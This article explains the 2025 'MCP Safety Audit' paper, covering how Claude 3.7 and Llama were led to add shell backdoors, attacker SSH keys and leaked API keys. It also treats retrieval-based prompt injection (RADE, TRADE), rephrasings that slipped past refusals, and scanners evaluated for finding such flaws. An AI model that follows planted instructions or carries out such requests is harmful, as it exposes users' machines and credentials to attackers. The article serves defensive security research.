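# The "MCP Safety Audit" paper (Radosevich and Halloran, April 2025)

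## The protocol, the paper and the test setup

*MCP Safety Audit* is a computer security paper that Brandon Radosevich and John Halloran posted in April 2025. Both worked at the US contractor Leidos, which funded the research through its Office of Technology. They studied the security risks of connecting a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to the files and accounts on a computer. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

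Radosevich and Halloran reported that two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, carried out some requests that would open the computer to an attacker or expose its passwords and keys, and refused others, depending on the wording. Claude also carried out harmful instructions it retrieved from a planted document. The paper also introduced McpSafetyScanner, a tool that uses AI agents to look for such weaknesses in an MCP installation.

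None of this depended on a programming error. The software that wrote files and the software that posted messages each did what it was designed to do. How MCP passes a request along helps explain why combining them is risky.

### How a request travels through MCP

Before MCP, a developer who wanted a chatbot to search a company's documents and post to its chat channels had to build a separate connector for each. Anthropic proposed one shared standard to replace these connectors in its announcement *Model Context Protocol* (25 November 2024). It also released ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and other services, and added MCP support to Claude Desktop, its app for Mac and Windows. Use has grown a great deal since. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025), Li and Gao analysed 67,057 MCP servers from six public registries. In its guidance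 *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency called MCP the "de facto standard" for communication among AI-driven services.

An MCP server is a program that offers a model tools, data and prompt templates through the protocol. A tool is a function on the server that the model can call, such as one that writes a file. The programmer Simon Willison explained in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025) that MCP servers are usually programs that people install and run on their own computers, not machines on the internet. The host is the application in which the user types, such as Claude Desktop.

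In an example from the official Model Context Protocol guide to local servers, a user asks Claude which work-related files are in the downloads folder. The host has already started a server that handles files and obtained a list of its tools, each with a plain-language description and the inputs it takes. The model receives this list along with the user's question. Because the model can only produce text, it writes a structured request that names a tool and the folder to look in. The host intercepts the request and, in Claude Desktop, shows the user an approval dialog. If the user agrees, the host passes the request to the server, which lists the folder and returns the result. The host adds the result to the conversation, and the model then either answers or calls another tool, so one sentence from the user can start a long chain of calls.

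The server runs with the permissions of the user's account. As the guide warns, it can perform any file operation that the user could perform by hand. The operating system would not normally distinguish a change that the model requested from one that the user made.

Under the design principles in the Model Context Protocol architecture overview, a server should receive only the information it needs, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host enforces these boundaries. But the results from every server enter the same conversation, which a single model reads. The model can therefore pass a secret from one server to another, even if every server follows the rules.

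### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as data but is written to make the model follow it as an instruction. The text might be in a web page, an email or a shared document. For example, a user might ask the model to summarize a web page that contains an instruction to do something else.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for something else, such as a surname. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which stop the database engine from interpreting the user's input as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025) that language models have no equivalent protection. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing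 inside it separates the user's text from text on a stranger's web page. The NCSC concluded that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as thoroughly as they can SQL injection.

A successful injection mostly produces a bad answer when the model can only chat, but when the model is connected to tools, it can change a file or send a message with the user's permissions. The approval dialog offers some protection if the user reads it and understands what the action would do.

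In most of the paper's demonstrations, a person with access to the chat typed the harmful request directly, which is not prompt injection. Radosevich and Halloran did use prompt injection in an attack they named retrieval-agent deception (RADE), where the instructions are in a document that the model later retrieves from a database.

### The four servers

Radosevich and Halloran used four MCP servers, which together offered 35 tools. The last column of the table shows what each server could access under the configuration file they published with the paper.

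| Server | Tools | What a model could do with them | What the configuration supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | 10 | Read, write, edit, move and search for files; create and list folders | The user's whole home directory |
| Slack | 8 | List channels and users, read message history, post messages and replies | An access token for a Slack workspace |
| Everything | 7 | Run test functions, one of which returns all environment variables | Keys for Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Hugging Face |
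| Chroma | 10 | Create collections of documents, add to them and search them | A data folder inside the home directory |

Filesystem and Slack are everyday tools. According to npm's *Slack MCP Server*, the Slack server connects Claude to a workspace on the office messaging service. Chroma is a database for AI applications that can search text by meaning as well as by exact words. According to Archestra's *Chroma MCP Server*, the Chroma server lets a model build collections of text and retrieve from them later, which is the function RADE exploits.

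Unlike the other servers, the Everything server was not meant for ordinary users. The documentation reproduced in Glama's *Everything MCP Server* describes it as a test server for people who build MCP applications. It has tools that echo a message, add two numbers or return a tiny image, and one that returns environment variables for debugging.

According to the paper, Filesystem, Slack and Everything came "natively packaged" with current versions of Claude Desktop, while Chroma did not, but this is true only in a loose sense. In the official Model Context Protocol guide, users add the Filesystem server themselves by editing a configuration file and restarting the app, and Willison described much the same arrangement at launch in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024). The paper's own configuration file has an entry for each of the four servers, with the command that starts it. Claude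 Desktop could run these servers, and Anthropic published the code for three of them, but it seems that installing the app did not switch them on. Someone who never added a server was not exposed to these attacks.

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol server repository have since archived the Slack server. They now warn that the remaining reference servers, including Filesystem and Everything, are teaching examples and not production-ready, but Anthropic still offers Filesystem to Claude users. Anthropic's *Filesystem* (2026) lists all ten tools from the paper, plus four newer ones.

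### The machines and the configuration

Radosevich and Halloran ran Claude 3.7 in Claude Desktop 0.8.1 on a Mac. For Llama, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, they used a short Python program as the host and ran the model on Hugging Face's inference service. In the published transcripts, Llama has only the Filesystem server, with access to the home directory of a test account. The transcripts show no approval step between the request and the report of the finished edit. Both models are now several generations old.

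Two choices in the Claude configuration largely determined what an attack could reach.

One choice was to open the whole home directory to the Filesystem server. A home directory contains hidden settings files, some of which control access to the machine. The command shell runs one such file every time the user opens a terminal window. Another lists the keys that the computer will accept for remote login over SSH. The example in the official guide opens only the Desktop and Downloads folders, and the guide advises users to grant access only to folders they are comfortable with Claude reading and modifying. If the test machine had followed that example, the Filesystem server should have rejected any attempt by the model to write to either hidden file. The test account's home directory was also open in the Llama runs.

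Radosevich and Halloran's other choice was to place API keys for Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Hugging Face in the environment of the Everything server. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an online service on the key owner's account, often at the owner's expense. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers commonly use them to supply keys without writing them into the code. The Everything server has no use for these keys, and the setup instructions in its documentation don't include them. Because the server has a tool that prints its environment variables, one call to that tool was enough to bring the keys into the conversation.

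That part of the setup is somewhat artificial, but people do put keys in this position. The example configuration for the GitHub server in the official repository puts an access token there, and the Slack server in the paper's own configuration gets its token the same way. It is unusual, however, to give valuable keys to a server that can output them, and most people who install MCP servers for daily work would have no reason to run Everything.

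The two choices also compound each other. On a Mac, Claude Desktop keeps its configuration file, which holds the tokens for every other server, inside the home directory. Giving the Filesystem server access to the entire home directory therefore exposes those tokens, and a model could read them with an ordinary file tool even without Everything installed.

### The three attack classes

Radosevich and Halloran sorted their attacks by outcome.

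Radosevich and Halloran use "malicious code execution" to mean placing harmful code in a user's system files so that it runs later. The model only edits a file, such as the one the shell reads at startup. The code runs when the victim next opens a terminal, perhaps days afterwards and with no AI involved.

Remote access control means giving an attacker immediate access to the victim's computer. In the demonstrations, the model was asked to add the attacker's key to the list that the machine accepts for SSH login. The access is immediate only if the computer accepts SSH connections and the attacker can reach it over the network. This attack overlaps with malicious code execution. The code that the paper's examples placed in the startup file also opened the machine to an outside connection, so either attack could give the attacker control. They differ in which file the model changes and in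 whether the victim has to do something before the attack takes effect.

Credential theft is the extraction of secrets, such as API keys, from files or environment variables. In the Llama runs, the keys were in a plain text file in the test account's home directory, and Claude could access them through the Everything server's debugging tool. This class of attack requires no write access to the computer. If the attacker is the person using the chat, they can read the secret in the model's reply. A remote attacker also needs a way to get it off the machine, which the Slack server provided in the Claude configuration.

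## What Claude and Llama were induced to do

### Direct requests to Claude

Radosevich and Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Audit*, began by typing requests directly into the chat. In one, they asked Claude to add a line to the shell's startup file. The line would make the computer wait for a connection and give a command shell to anyone who connected. They had encoded the command in octal, a number notation that hides text from a casual reader. Claude decoded it, explained that it would open a backdoor, and declined to add it.

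Radosevich and Halloran also asked Claude to add a nearly identical line in plain text. Claude said the line could expose the system to security risks, then found the startup file, read it and added the line anyway, with a comment describing it. They carried out this attack in full, and the attacker gained access to the machine when the victim opened a new terminal.

Claude also refused a request made in plain text, which doesn't fit the explanation that the encoding made it suspicious. Halloran (2025) summarized the result in roughly that way in *MCP Safety Training*, a follow-up paper posted a month later. In the plain-text transcript, the user asked for a startup line that would connect out from the machine and offer a shell at the other end. Claude explained the danger and asked what the user was trying to do. The user claimed to be an IT developer with an angry boss and a million dollars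 at stake, but Claude still refused and suggested talking to the company's security team. The line pointed back at the user's own computer, so it was arguably less dangerous than the one Claude had agreed to add.

Requests for remote access also had mixed results. Claude refused one request to add an attacker's key to the file of keys accepted for SSH login, citing security, but carried out another without mentioning security. In a third, the user told Claude to do it without arguing, and Claude created the file and only afterwards advised that keys should come from trusted sources. It also noticed that the key looked too short to be complete. If it was incomplete, nobody could have logged in with it, so the transcript is evidence that Claude would comply but not that the intrusion would have worked.

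### Direct requests to Llama

Llama, which had only the Filesystem server, completed requests in all three attack classes. It added a backdoor line to the startup file in two transcripts and wrote an attacker's key to the SSH list in another. Credential theft took three ordinary questions: which directories Llama could access, which files were in them, and whether one text file had any lines mentioning OpenAI or Hugging Face. In reply to the third question, Llama printed the keys for both services and offered further help.

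According to Radosevich and Halloran, Llama noted possible malicious uses when it edited the startup file but raised no security concerns about remote access or credentials. The transcripts in their appendix partly contradict this. In one of the two credential transcripts, Llama warned that the keys were sensitive and needed careful handling. In one of the startup-file transcripts, it gave only practical cautions, such as when the change would take effect.

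In all three attack classes, Llama refused when the user stated a harmful purpose. The appendix has five such refusals, in which the user talked of hacking someone, stealing information, breaking into a system or adding a backdoor. Radosevich and Halloran write that the stated purpose was the only difference between the refused requests and the completed ones, but the credential theft requests also differed in wording. The completed request was a question about lines in the file, while the refused one was an order to search it.

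In *Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), Halloran calls harmful requests without the words that commonly trigger a refusal "falsely benign attacks."

It is harder to tell whether Llama was reacting to the words themselves. "Hack" and "steal" appeared in sentences that declared an intention to do harm, so a model would refuse whether it understood the sentence or only matched keywords. Separating the two explanations would require trying the same words in a harmless request, such as one to save notes on keeping hackers out. Radosevich and Halloran did not report such a test.

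### How much the refusals prove

Radosevich and Halloran concluded from these results that a developer who sees a model refuse a dangerous request might come away with "a false sense of security", because a small change in the request might get a different answer. They advised developers not to rely on guardrails alone, and to limit what the MCP server itself allows. They used "guardrails" to mean everything that makes a model service refuse, including any separate filters, because an outsider who sees Claude refuse can't tell which part of the service caused the refusal.

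One refusal and one completed attack are enough to support that advice, but not to establish how often either model complies, or why. The paper consists of individual transcripts, with no success rates and no systematic repetition, although one Llama request appears twice and is refused both times. Model outputs are partly random, so the same request can succeed in one run and fail in the next. If Claude refused half of all backdoor requests regardless of wording, a single trial of each version would produce the published result, refusal of the octal version and compliance with the plain-text one, one time in four.

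Halloran took up this problem in the follow-up paper. He argued that researchers need to generate several answers to each prompt, and he measured refusals that way. His reasoning also supports the original paper, because an attacker needs only one success to get into a machine. If a model refused nine times out of ten and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time.

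Owners add SSH keys to set up remote login and often search their own files for API keys, and a model usually cannot tell whether the owner or an intruder is typing. A shell that is open to anyone who connects has few innocent uses, so Claude had good reason to refuse to add one and less excuse when it did. But in the Llama credential transcripts, a user asks for the contents of a file in the account Llama is working in. Whether that is theft depends on who the user is, which the conversation doesn't show. This weakens the case that Llama's guardrails failed, but strengthens the case for limits outside the model.

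Radosevich and Halloran concede that direct requests pose a low threat in most settings, because the attacker needs access to the victim's machine. They argue that the threat rises sharply in shared offices and other communal spaces. But someone there at an unlocked computer could usually open a terminal and make the same change by hand, with no risk of a refusal. The model would help an attacker more where people can use the chat but not the computer behind it, as with a company chatbot. Radosevich and Halloran warn about a similar case, applications that combine Llama with the Filesystem server, but they did not test one that outsiders could use.

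### Retrieval-agent deception

A RADE attacker doesn't need access to the victim's machine. The attacker writes instructions into a document about some theme and publishes it. The victim downloads the document, adds it to a vector database, and later asks the model for information about that theme. The model retrieves the document, reads the instructions and may follow them.

A vector database is a store of text that software can search by meaning. An embedding function, *e*, converts each passage into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with many dimensions. The function is trained to place passages with similar meanings close together. In the procedure Halloran describes in the 2026 paper, the software converts the query *x* into a point *e(x)* in the same way, ranks each stored point *z* by its distance *d(e(x), z)* from the query, and returns the *k* nearest passages. A search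 for "cars" can therefore find a passage about automobiles. The distance depends only on the text, not on who wrote it or whether they can be trusted. To make the model retrieve a document for a certain theme, an attacker mostly just has to write about that theme.

Security researchers call a program in Claude's position a confused deputy because the attacker tricks it into using authority that the attacker lacks. Willison pointed out that the weakness appears whenever a model that can use tools also reads text from people the user has no reason to trust, and is not inherent to MCP.

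Radosevich and Halloran demonstrated RADE twice, both times on Claude Desktop with "MCP" as the theme. Each planted file looked like praise for the Filesystem server and described the harmful action as a convenient automatic feature of the server.

In the credential demonstration, this supposed feature was to send OpenAI and Hugging Face keys over Slack to a named person. The user had Claude build the database with Chroma, then told it to look up MCP and perform any actions in the results. Claude retrieved the document and treated the feature as a kind of security monitoring. It called the Everything server's debugging tool and found both keys. Then it listed the Slack channels, chose one about AI security and tried to post there. The post failed because Claude had not joined the channel, so it looked up the workspace's users instead and sent a direct message to the person named in the document.

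After the query, Claude made six tool calls across three servers. The planted text wrongly attributed a function to the Filesystem server and did not mention the Everything server. Claude worked out for itself which of the available tools to use, and found another way to post when its first attempt failed. An attacker might therefore not need to know exactly which servers a victim has installed, as long as those servers together provide every ability the attack needs.

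The paper is inconsistent about who received the keys. In the main text, Radosevich and Halloran write that Claude posted a company-wide Slack notification, and they explain in a caption that the Slack app involved notifies everyone in the organization after it posts. The appendix transcript contains only the failed channel post and the direct message to one person. Both accounts could be true if the app also broadcast its direct messages, but the transcript doesn't confirm that. Claude sent the keys over Slack in both accounts, but who received them matters to an attacker. The server worked with a single Slack workspace, so an outsider would normally have needed an account there, or help from someone who had one, to read a message sent to one person.

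In the remote-access demonstration, the planted text described the Filesystem server as automatically creating an SSH key file containing the attacker's key. The user again told Claude to query the database for MCP and act on the results. Claude retrieved the text through Chroma and used the Filesystem server to create the file. Radosevich and Halloran say this gave the attacker immediate access, but they document only the creation of the file, not a login with the key.

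Radosevich and Halloran rated RADE a significantly higher threat than direct requests because the attacker doesn't need direct access to the victim's machine. The victim must unknowingly help by downloading the file and adding it to a database. Halloran acknowledged in the follow-up that the download step gives users some chance to be cautious, and presented a version of the attack that works from a web page.

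### What the user approved

In both demonstrations, the user had told Claude to act on whatever it found. In the credential transcript, Claude cited this instruction before looking for the keys and again before turning to Slack. The attacker still deceived the user, who did not know what the document contained. If the user had only asked for information about MCP, Claude might have summarized the document and stopped, but Radosevich and Halloran do not report testing this.

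A demonstration from the same month suggests that such a broad instruction isn't always necessary. In *MCP*, a report for the security company HiddenLayer, Schulz, Martin and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asked Claude Desktop only for help reviewing a tax document. Instructions hidden in the document led Claude to collect data from the user's files and send it to an outside address. This too is a single demonstration, and HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks.

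Radosevich and Halloran do not discuss whether Claude Desktop asked for approval before using each tool. The version of the protocol in force at the time, described in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024), recommended that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that applications show users what they were about to send to a server. Willison urged developers to treat these recommendations as requirements. Model Context Protocol's current guide says that Claude Desktop asks for approval before every file operation, but the guide describes a later version of the app.

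The closest evidence for April 2025 comes from Schulz and colleagues, who tested Claude Desktop. In their tests, the app asked for approval the first time Claude called a given tool in a chat, then applied the user's answer to later calls.

If the app behaved this way on Radosevich and Halloran's machine, the user would have had to accept up to five approval dialogs in the credential demonstration, one for each different tool. Claude called the tool for posting Slack messages twice, first for the channel post that failed and then for the direct message with the keys, so the user's approval of the first call would have covered the second. In the remote-access demonstration, the user would have had to approve the tool that wrote the key file, unless Claude had already used it in that chat.

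A user who read these dialogs carefully might have stopped either attack. Schulz and colleagues doubt that many users would, because people who see frequent requests learn to click through them. A user who had just told Claude to perform any actions it finds would also expect some dialogs. The dialogs offer no protection against direct requests, since the attacker is at the keyboard and can approve everything.

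### Which attacks worked on which model

Radosevich and Halloran conclude that both models are susceptible to all three attack classes. Earlier in the paper, they make the stronger claim that this is true when the models are prompted directly. The published demonstrations cover only some of these cases.

| Attack class | Claude, direct request | Llama, direct request | Claude, RADE |
|---|---|---|---|
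| Malicious code execution | Completed and refused | Completed; refused with "hack" | Not shown |
| Remote access control | Completed and refused | Completed; refused with "backdoor" and "break into" | Completed |
| Credential theft | Not shown | Completed; refused with "steal" | Completed |

Claude revealed credentials only under RADE, and Radosevich and Halloran report no RADE test on Llama. It is unclear whether Claude would also have revealed the keys to someone who simply asked for them, because they did not test this, though they could have done so easily with the Everything server already connected.

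## McpSafetyScanner and how well it works

Radosevich and Halloran advised developers to limit what an MCP server allows rather than rely on the model to refuse. They built McpSafetyScanner to help work out what to limit. Developers can scan a server before releasing it, and users can scan servers they have already installed.

### From configuration file to report

The scanner reads the configuration file that lists a user's MCP servers, the same file that Claude Desktop uses. To run the scanner, users install the program, supply an OpenAI API key and point it at this file (Radosevich and Halloran, 2025, *MCPSafetyScanner* documentation). The scanner doesn't need the servers' source code, and it can examine every server in the file together.

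McpSafetyScanner uses three AI agents, each a language model with its own role. The "hacker" agent connects to the servers, lists their tools, data and prompt templates, and proposes ways to exploit them. The "security auditor" agent searches the web, the preprint site arXiv and the technology forum Hacker News for related flaws and ways to fix them. The "supervisor" agent combines the results into a report that pairs examples of attacks with suggested fixes. In the paper, all three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and one scan of the four servers took 46.6 seconds.

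The agents run on OpenAI's service, so anything a server returns to them leaves the user's computer. For example, an agent that called the Everything server's debugging tool would send OpenAI every key stored there. Replacing such keys with dummy ones before scanning a real installation would be safer.

The code looks like a small research release. A copy under another GitHub user's account has three commits and no packaged versions, but it would lack anything Radosevich and Halloran later added to the original.

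### The two published reports

Radosevich and Halloran published reports from two scans of their four servers. The table compares the reports with the steps Claude and Llama carried out in the demonstrations.

| Step in the demonstrated attacks | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|
| Adding code to the shell's startup file | Only a system-wide startup script | Yes |
| Adding an attacker's SSH key | Yes | No |
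| Reading secrets from a file | Yes | No |
| Printing environment variables | Yes | Yes |
| Sending secrets over Slack | No | Yes |
| Following instructions retrieved through Chroma | No | No |

Each report missed something the other caught. The paper's summary combines findings from both, so it looks more complete than either scan was.

Some of the example attacks could not have worked as written. In one entry in the first report, the attacker adds an SSH key with a shell command, but none of the four servers could run shell commands. Several others change files outside the user's home directory. If the scan used the configuration published with the paper, the Filesystem server should have rejected those changes.

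Neither report describes RADE. The second comes closest, with a warning that someone could use Chroma to store bogus data or hide malicious content. It has separate entries on environment variables and Slack, but no entry connects the three or mentions that a model might follow instructions in a document it retrieves.

Two of the suggested fixes are to restrict the directories in which the file tools can operate and to remove unnecessary environment variables. These address the choices that had made the test machine so exposed, and either would have blocked some of the demonstrated attacks. Another is to set the SSH key file's permissions so that only its owner can read or change it. This wouldn't have helped, because the Filesystem server runs as the owner. In one of the demonstrations, Claude had recommended the same setting just after creating the key file for the attacker.

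Much of the rest is generic. The first report ends with advice about web applications that let visitors read files through a specially written address, and about programs that run with another user's privileges, neither of which has much to do with these servers. The second report ends by recommending role-based access control, logging and regular penetration testing, which would suit almost any computer system. Neither report recommends removing the Everything server, which was the simplest fix for the leaked keys.

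Radosevich and Halloran concluded that the scanner can catch the exploits behind their attacks. That is fair for most of the individual steps, but they already knew what was wrong with these servers. A program that warned about every tool able to write a file or print a variable would have done about as well. The scanner's entries are also only scenarios, with no record of an agent successfully carrying out an attack.

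Radosevich and Halloran note that the agents' output varies, so more scans may find more vulnerabilities. They don't report how often the scanner flags harmless servers (false positives) or misses vulnerable ones (false negatives). Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPGuard*, credit the scanner with "validated accuracy", but they were surveying MCP defences and did not test it.

### A test on 260 servers

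Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026) seem to be the only outside researchers who have measured McpSafetyScanner's accuracy. In *VIPER-MCP*, they compared their own scanner, also called VIPER-MCP, with McpSafetyScanner and Cisco's open-source *mcp-scanner*.

They tested for coding flaws in which untrusted input reaches a dangerous function without adequate checks. They found one in bytebot, an open-source agent that operates a computer. Its tool for writing files inserted the requested file path into a command that ran with administrator rights, so an attacker could put their own command in the path and the server would run it. Other flaws in the test let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder or make the server contact addresses it shouldn't.

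Of the 260 servers, 130 had a known flaw of this general type. Sun and colleagues had found 67 of these with VIPER-MCP, and they rebuilt the other 63 from public vulnerability disclosures. For the other 130, they chose benign servers with a similar mix of programming languages and range of tool counts. Two security experts independently checked each benign server for exploitable flaws of the same type.

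All three scanners used GPT-5.4, a much newer model than GPT-4o. McpSafetyScanner normally produces a free-text report, so Sun and colleagues changed its reporting prompt to make it give a verdict of vulnerable or benign.

| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged | Benign servers flagged | Share of flagged servers that were vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| McpSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 (36.2%) | 56 of 130 (43.1%) | 45.6% |
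| Cisco | 35 of 130 (26.9%) | 32 of 130 (24.6%) | 52.2% |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 (92.3%) | 0 of 130 | 100% |

McpSafetyScanner flagged a smaller share of the vulnerable servers than of the benign ones, and 83 of the 157 servers it passed were vulnerable. Its results therefore gave no useful information about this kind of flaw, and flagging servers at random would have worked about as well. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two flag rates about a quarter of the time, so the results do not establish that the scanner was worse than random.

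Sun and colleagues attribute the false alarms to reports that treated ordinary abilities, such as file access, as evidence of compromise. They attribute the misses to probing without the source code, which often failed to reach the flawed part of the program. Their explanation fits the numbers. They had matched the two groups of servers on the number of tools, so the scanner would flag both at similar rates if its verdict depended mostly on how powerful a server's tools looked.

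Cisco's scanner did little better, raising fewer false alarms but also catching fewer vulnerable servers. In this test it used a language model to judge tools from their descriptions, which don't reveal mistakes in the tools' code.

VIPER-MCP starts with the code, tracing paths from a tool's inputs to dangerous functions. It then runs the server and has an AI agent try to exploit each path through plain-language requests. A monitor inside the server records whether the attacker's input reaches the dangerous function. If it doesn't, VIPER-MCP rewrites the request and tries again. It reports a flaw only after the monitor records the input reaching the function, so false alarms should be rare.

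VIPER-MCP is slower, averaging about 15 minutes per server, and requires source code that it can run in isolation. *Exposed by Design*, a 2026 study of internet-facing MCP servers, classes VIPER-MCP as a tool for examining code repositories, not servers already in use.

### What the test leaves out

Sun and colleagues did not count tools that are dangerous by design, such as one meant to run any command. They also left out problems in how a user had set up a server. The 2025 paper was about these risks, such as the Filesystem server's access to the whole home directory and the Everything server's debugging tool.

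The test could count a server like either of these as benign, which would make a warning about it a false alarm. Some of McpSafetyScanner's 56 false alarms may have been reasonable warnings about powerful tools, but it is hard to know how many. A user would learn little about what to change from a bare verdict of "vulnerable", though the free-text reports at least name the tools.

The scanner may also have identified fewer than 47 of the known flaws, because a verdict of "vulnerable" counted as a catch even if the scanner had flagged something else. Radosevich and Halloran demonstrated it on risky tools and settings, but nobody seems to have measured how reliably it finds those.

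The choice of servers favoured VIPER-MCP, which had already found 67 of the 130 flaws. Sun and colleagues say its ten misses were types of flaw it does not yet look for, so all ten should be among the 63 servers from public disclosures. That would mean VIPER-MCP caught 53 of those 63, or 84%, still far ahead of the other scanners' overall results. The selection may also have made McpSafetyScanner's catch rate look worse, if VIPER-MCP tends to find flaws that are visible only in code. The selection can't have caused the false alarms, which came from a different set of servers.

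Repeating the scan, as Radosevich and Halloran suggest, would not solve the problem by itself, because a user who kept every warning from several scans would catch more of the vulnerable servers but also flag more of the harmless ones.

### Other scanners

Two later tools come closer to the risks in the 2025 paper. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) introduces mcp-sec-audit, which looks for dangerous abilities such as writing files or running commands. One component reads a server's code, and another observes the server as it runs. In a trial on nine vulnerable servers, the second component detected all nine. The first detected both Python servers but none of the seven in JavaScript, which it could not yet analyse properly. However, a user who installs the Filesystem server already knows that it can write files. They need to know whether it can write to the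 wrong ones, which is harder to detect.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes SandScope, which plants recognisable dummy values in environment variables, files and tool inputs. It then calls the server's tools and checks whether any of the dummy values appear in text that the model would read. This should catch the Everything server's debugging tool. But SandScope's automatic exploration avoids tools that seem likely to write, create or delete anything, so it would probably skip the tools used to plant backdoors and SSH keys in the demonstrations.

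Many servers are also hard to run automatically. Tan and colleagues completed a basic scan on only 35 of 100 repositories. In a deeper pass, they reran 33 of these and found planted values in the output of 12. Some of those values may have been inputs that a tool repeated back, which is not a leak.

The security company Invariant Labs built MCP-Scan mainly to find malicious servers, whereas the servers in the 2025 paper were legitimate ones that an attacker misused. According to Invariant Labs' *mcp-scan* (2025), the program retrieves each tool's description and checks it for hidden instructions. It also keeps a fingerprint of each tool to detect later changes. More recent versions warn about "toxic flows", which are risky combinations of tools. These warnings come closer to RADE than anything in McpSafetyScanner's two reports.

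MCP-Scan gained users quickly. On 24 April 2025, the company announced in *Announcing our partnership with Smithery* that Smithery, an online directory, was using MCP-Scan to check all of its MCP servers. MCP-Scan's repository had about 1,400 GitHub stars by January 2026, and Cisco's scanner had 930 by May.

Wide use is not evidence that a scanner is accurate. In *When MCP Servers Attack*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested MCP-Scan and Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard on 120 malicious servers they had generated, and judged both scanners inadequate. They did not test McpSafetyScanner.

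Checking descriptions also covers only a small part of the problem. Li and Gao's scanner, MCPInspect, examines both descriptions and code. It found 833 servers with exploitable coding flaws but only 18 with suspicious descriptions.

### The claim to be first

Radosevich and Halloran call McpSafetyScanner the first "agentic" tool, meaning one that uses AI agents, for assessing the security of any MCP server. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) goes further and credits them with the first automated tool of any kind for this purpose.

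The broader claim depends on a difference of days. Invariant Labs created the MCP-Scan repository on 7 April 2025 and released the program on 11 April, when it published *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025). Radosevich and Halloran posted their paper in early April. Its abstract links to McpSafetyScanner's code, but in the conclusion they write that they are still working to release it, so it is unclear which program other people could run first.

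Radosevich and Halloran's own, narrower claim is better supported, because MCP-Scan checked the descriptions it retrieved but did not send agents to explore a server and propose attacks.

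## Reception, follow-up research and changes to the protocol

### Citations

Other researchers have mostly cited the paper as early evidence that connecting a model to MCP servers is risky. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), which presents a dataset of known MCP flaws, lists it among the first security assessments of the protocol and repeats the audit's main finding about Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3.

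Some citations of the paper are inaccurate. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, cites it for the risk that a model makes up a tool's parameters and sensitive data ends up in a public log. Radosevich and Halloran didn't demonstrate such an accident; Claude sent the keys over Slack because it followed instructions in a planted document. *MCPXKIT* (2025) credits McpSafetyScanner with "adversarial training" between its hacker and auditor agents, but these agents don't train against each other.

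The US National Security Agency's guidance of May 2026 doesn't cite the paper, though its 25 references include work by Invariant Labs and HiddenLayer. The guidance also names four MCP security scanners, but not McpSafetyScanner.

### An attack from a web page

Halloran extended RADE in the May 2025 follow-up so that the victim no longer has to download a file. In the new version, Total Retrieval-Agent Deception (TRADE), the attacker only has to post a web page.

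Halloran's page was a recipe for vegan black bean chili, followed by instructions written to come up in searches about MCP. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to add the page to a vector database. Claude read the page through Puppeteer, an MCP server that controls a web browser, and stored it with Chroma. When the user later searched the database for MCP, Claude retrieved the instructions and carried them out with the Filesystem server.

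Halloran demonstrated this with two attacks. One gave the attacker immediate access to the machine, and the other planted code that would give the attacker access whenever the machine restarted or the user opened a new terminal. Halloran reports that in the second attack, Claude recognised that the instructions were malicious but followed them anyway.

The victim still has to save the page and later search for the attacker's topic. A vector database returns the closest passages it has, even if none is close, so a recipe page can easily come up in a search about MCP when the database holds little else. In a large collection, real documents on the subject could rank above it. Halloran warns that companies that automatically collect web pages through MCP could trigger such attacks without anyone choosing the page, but the paper doesn't test such a system.

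### Measuring refusals

The original paper did not report success rates. To measure them, Halloran built a dataset of falsely benign attacks, starting from about 34,000 entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A language model turned each entry into Linux commands and judged whether the Filesystem server's ten tools could achieve the same result. That left 1,150 attacks, which the model rewrote as friendly requests. Halloran kept 115 for testing and used the rest for training.

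Each model answered every test request ten times. Under Halloran's "strict" measure, a model gets credit for a request only if it refuses all ten times. This suits attacks in which a single success can give an attacker full control of the machine.

Of the eight open models, Llama-3.1-8B did best, but its strict refusal rate was only 23.8%. Refusal rates based on the average answer were about four times as high as the strict rates.

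Halloran then tried to improve the models with direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of safety training. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one not. For a request *x*, let *r(x, y)* be the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability of giving answer *y* to the original model's. Training increases *r* for the preferred answer relative to *r* for the other. In Halloran's pairs, the preferred answer to an attack was a refusal, and the other was the series of tool calls that would carry out the attack.

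The paper's averages for this step contradict each other. Halloran reports an average improvement of 87%, but gives an average strict refusal rate of 8.5% before training and 6.7% after it. The 6.7% appears to be wrong, because two of the eight models reached 34% and 23.9% after training, which would put the average above 7% even if the other six never refused anything. The results for individual models are safer to cite. Even the best model did not strictly refuse about two-thirds of the requests.

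The test also differs from the attack that motivated this work. In TRADE, the user asks an innocent question and the harmful instruction arrives later in a search result, whereas in the test the user makes the harmful request directly. The refusal rates therefore measure resistance to direct requests, and a model with a high refusal rate could still follow harmful instructions planted in a web page.

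### Examples at run time

In the 2026 follow-up paper, Halloran tested DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that also uses labels for safe and unsafe answers, on five open models. Neither method raised any model's refusal rate above 47%.

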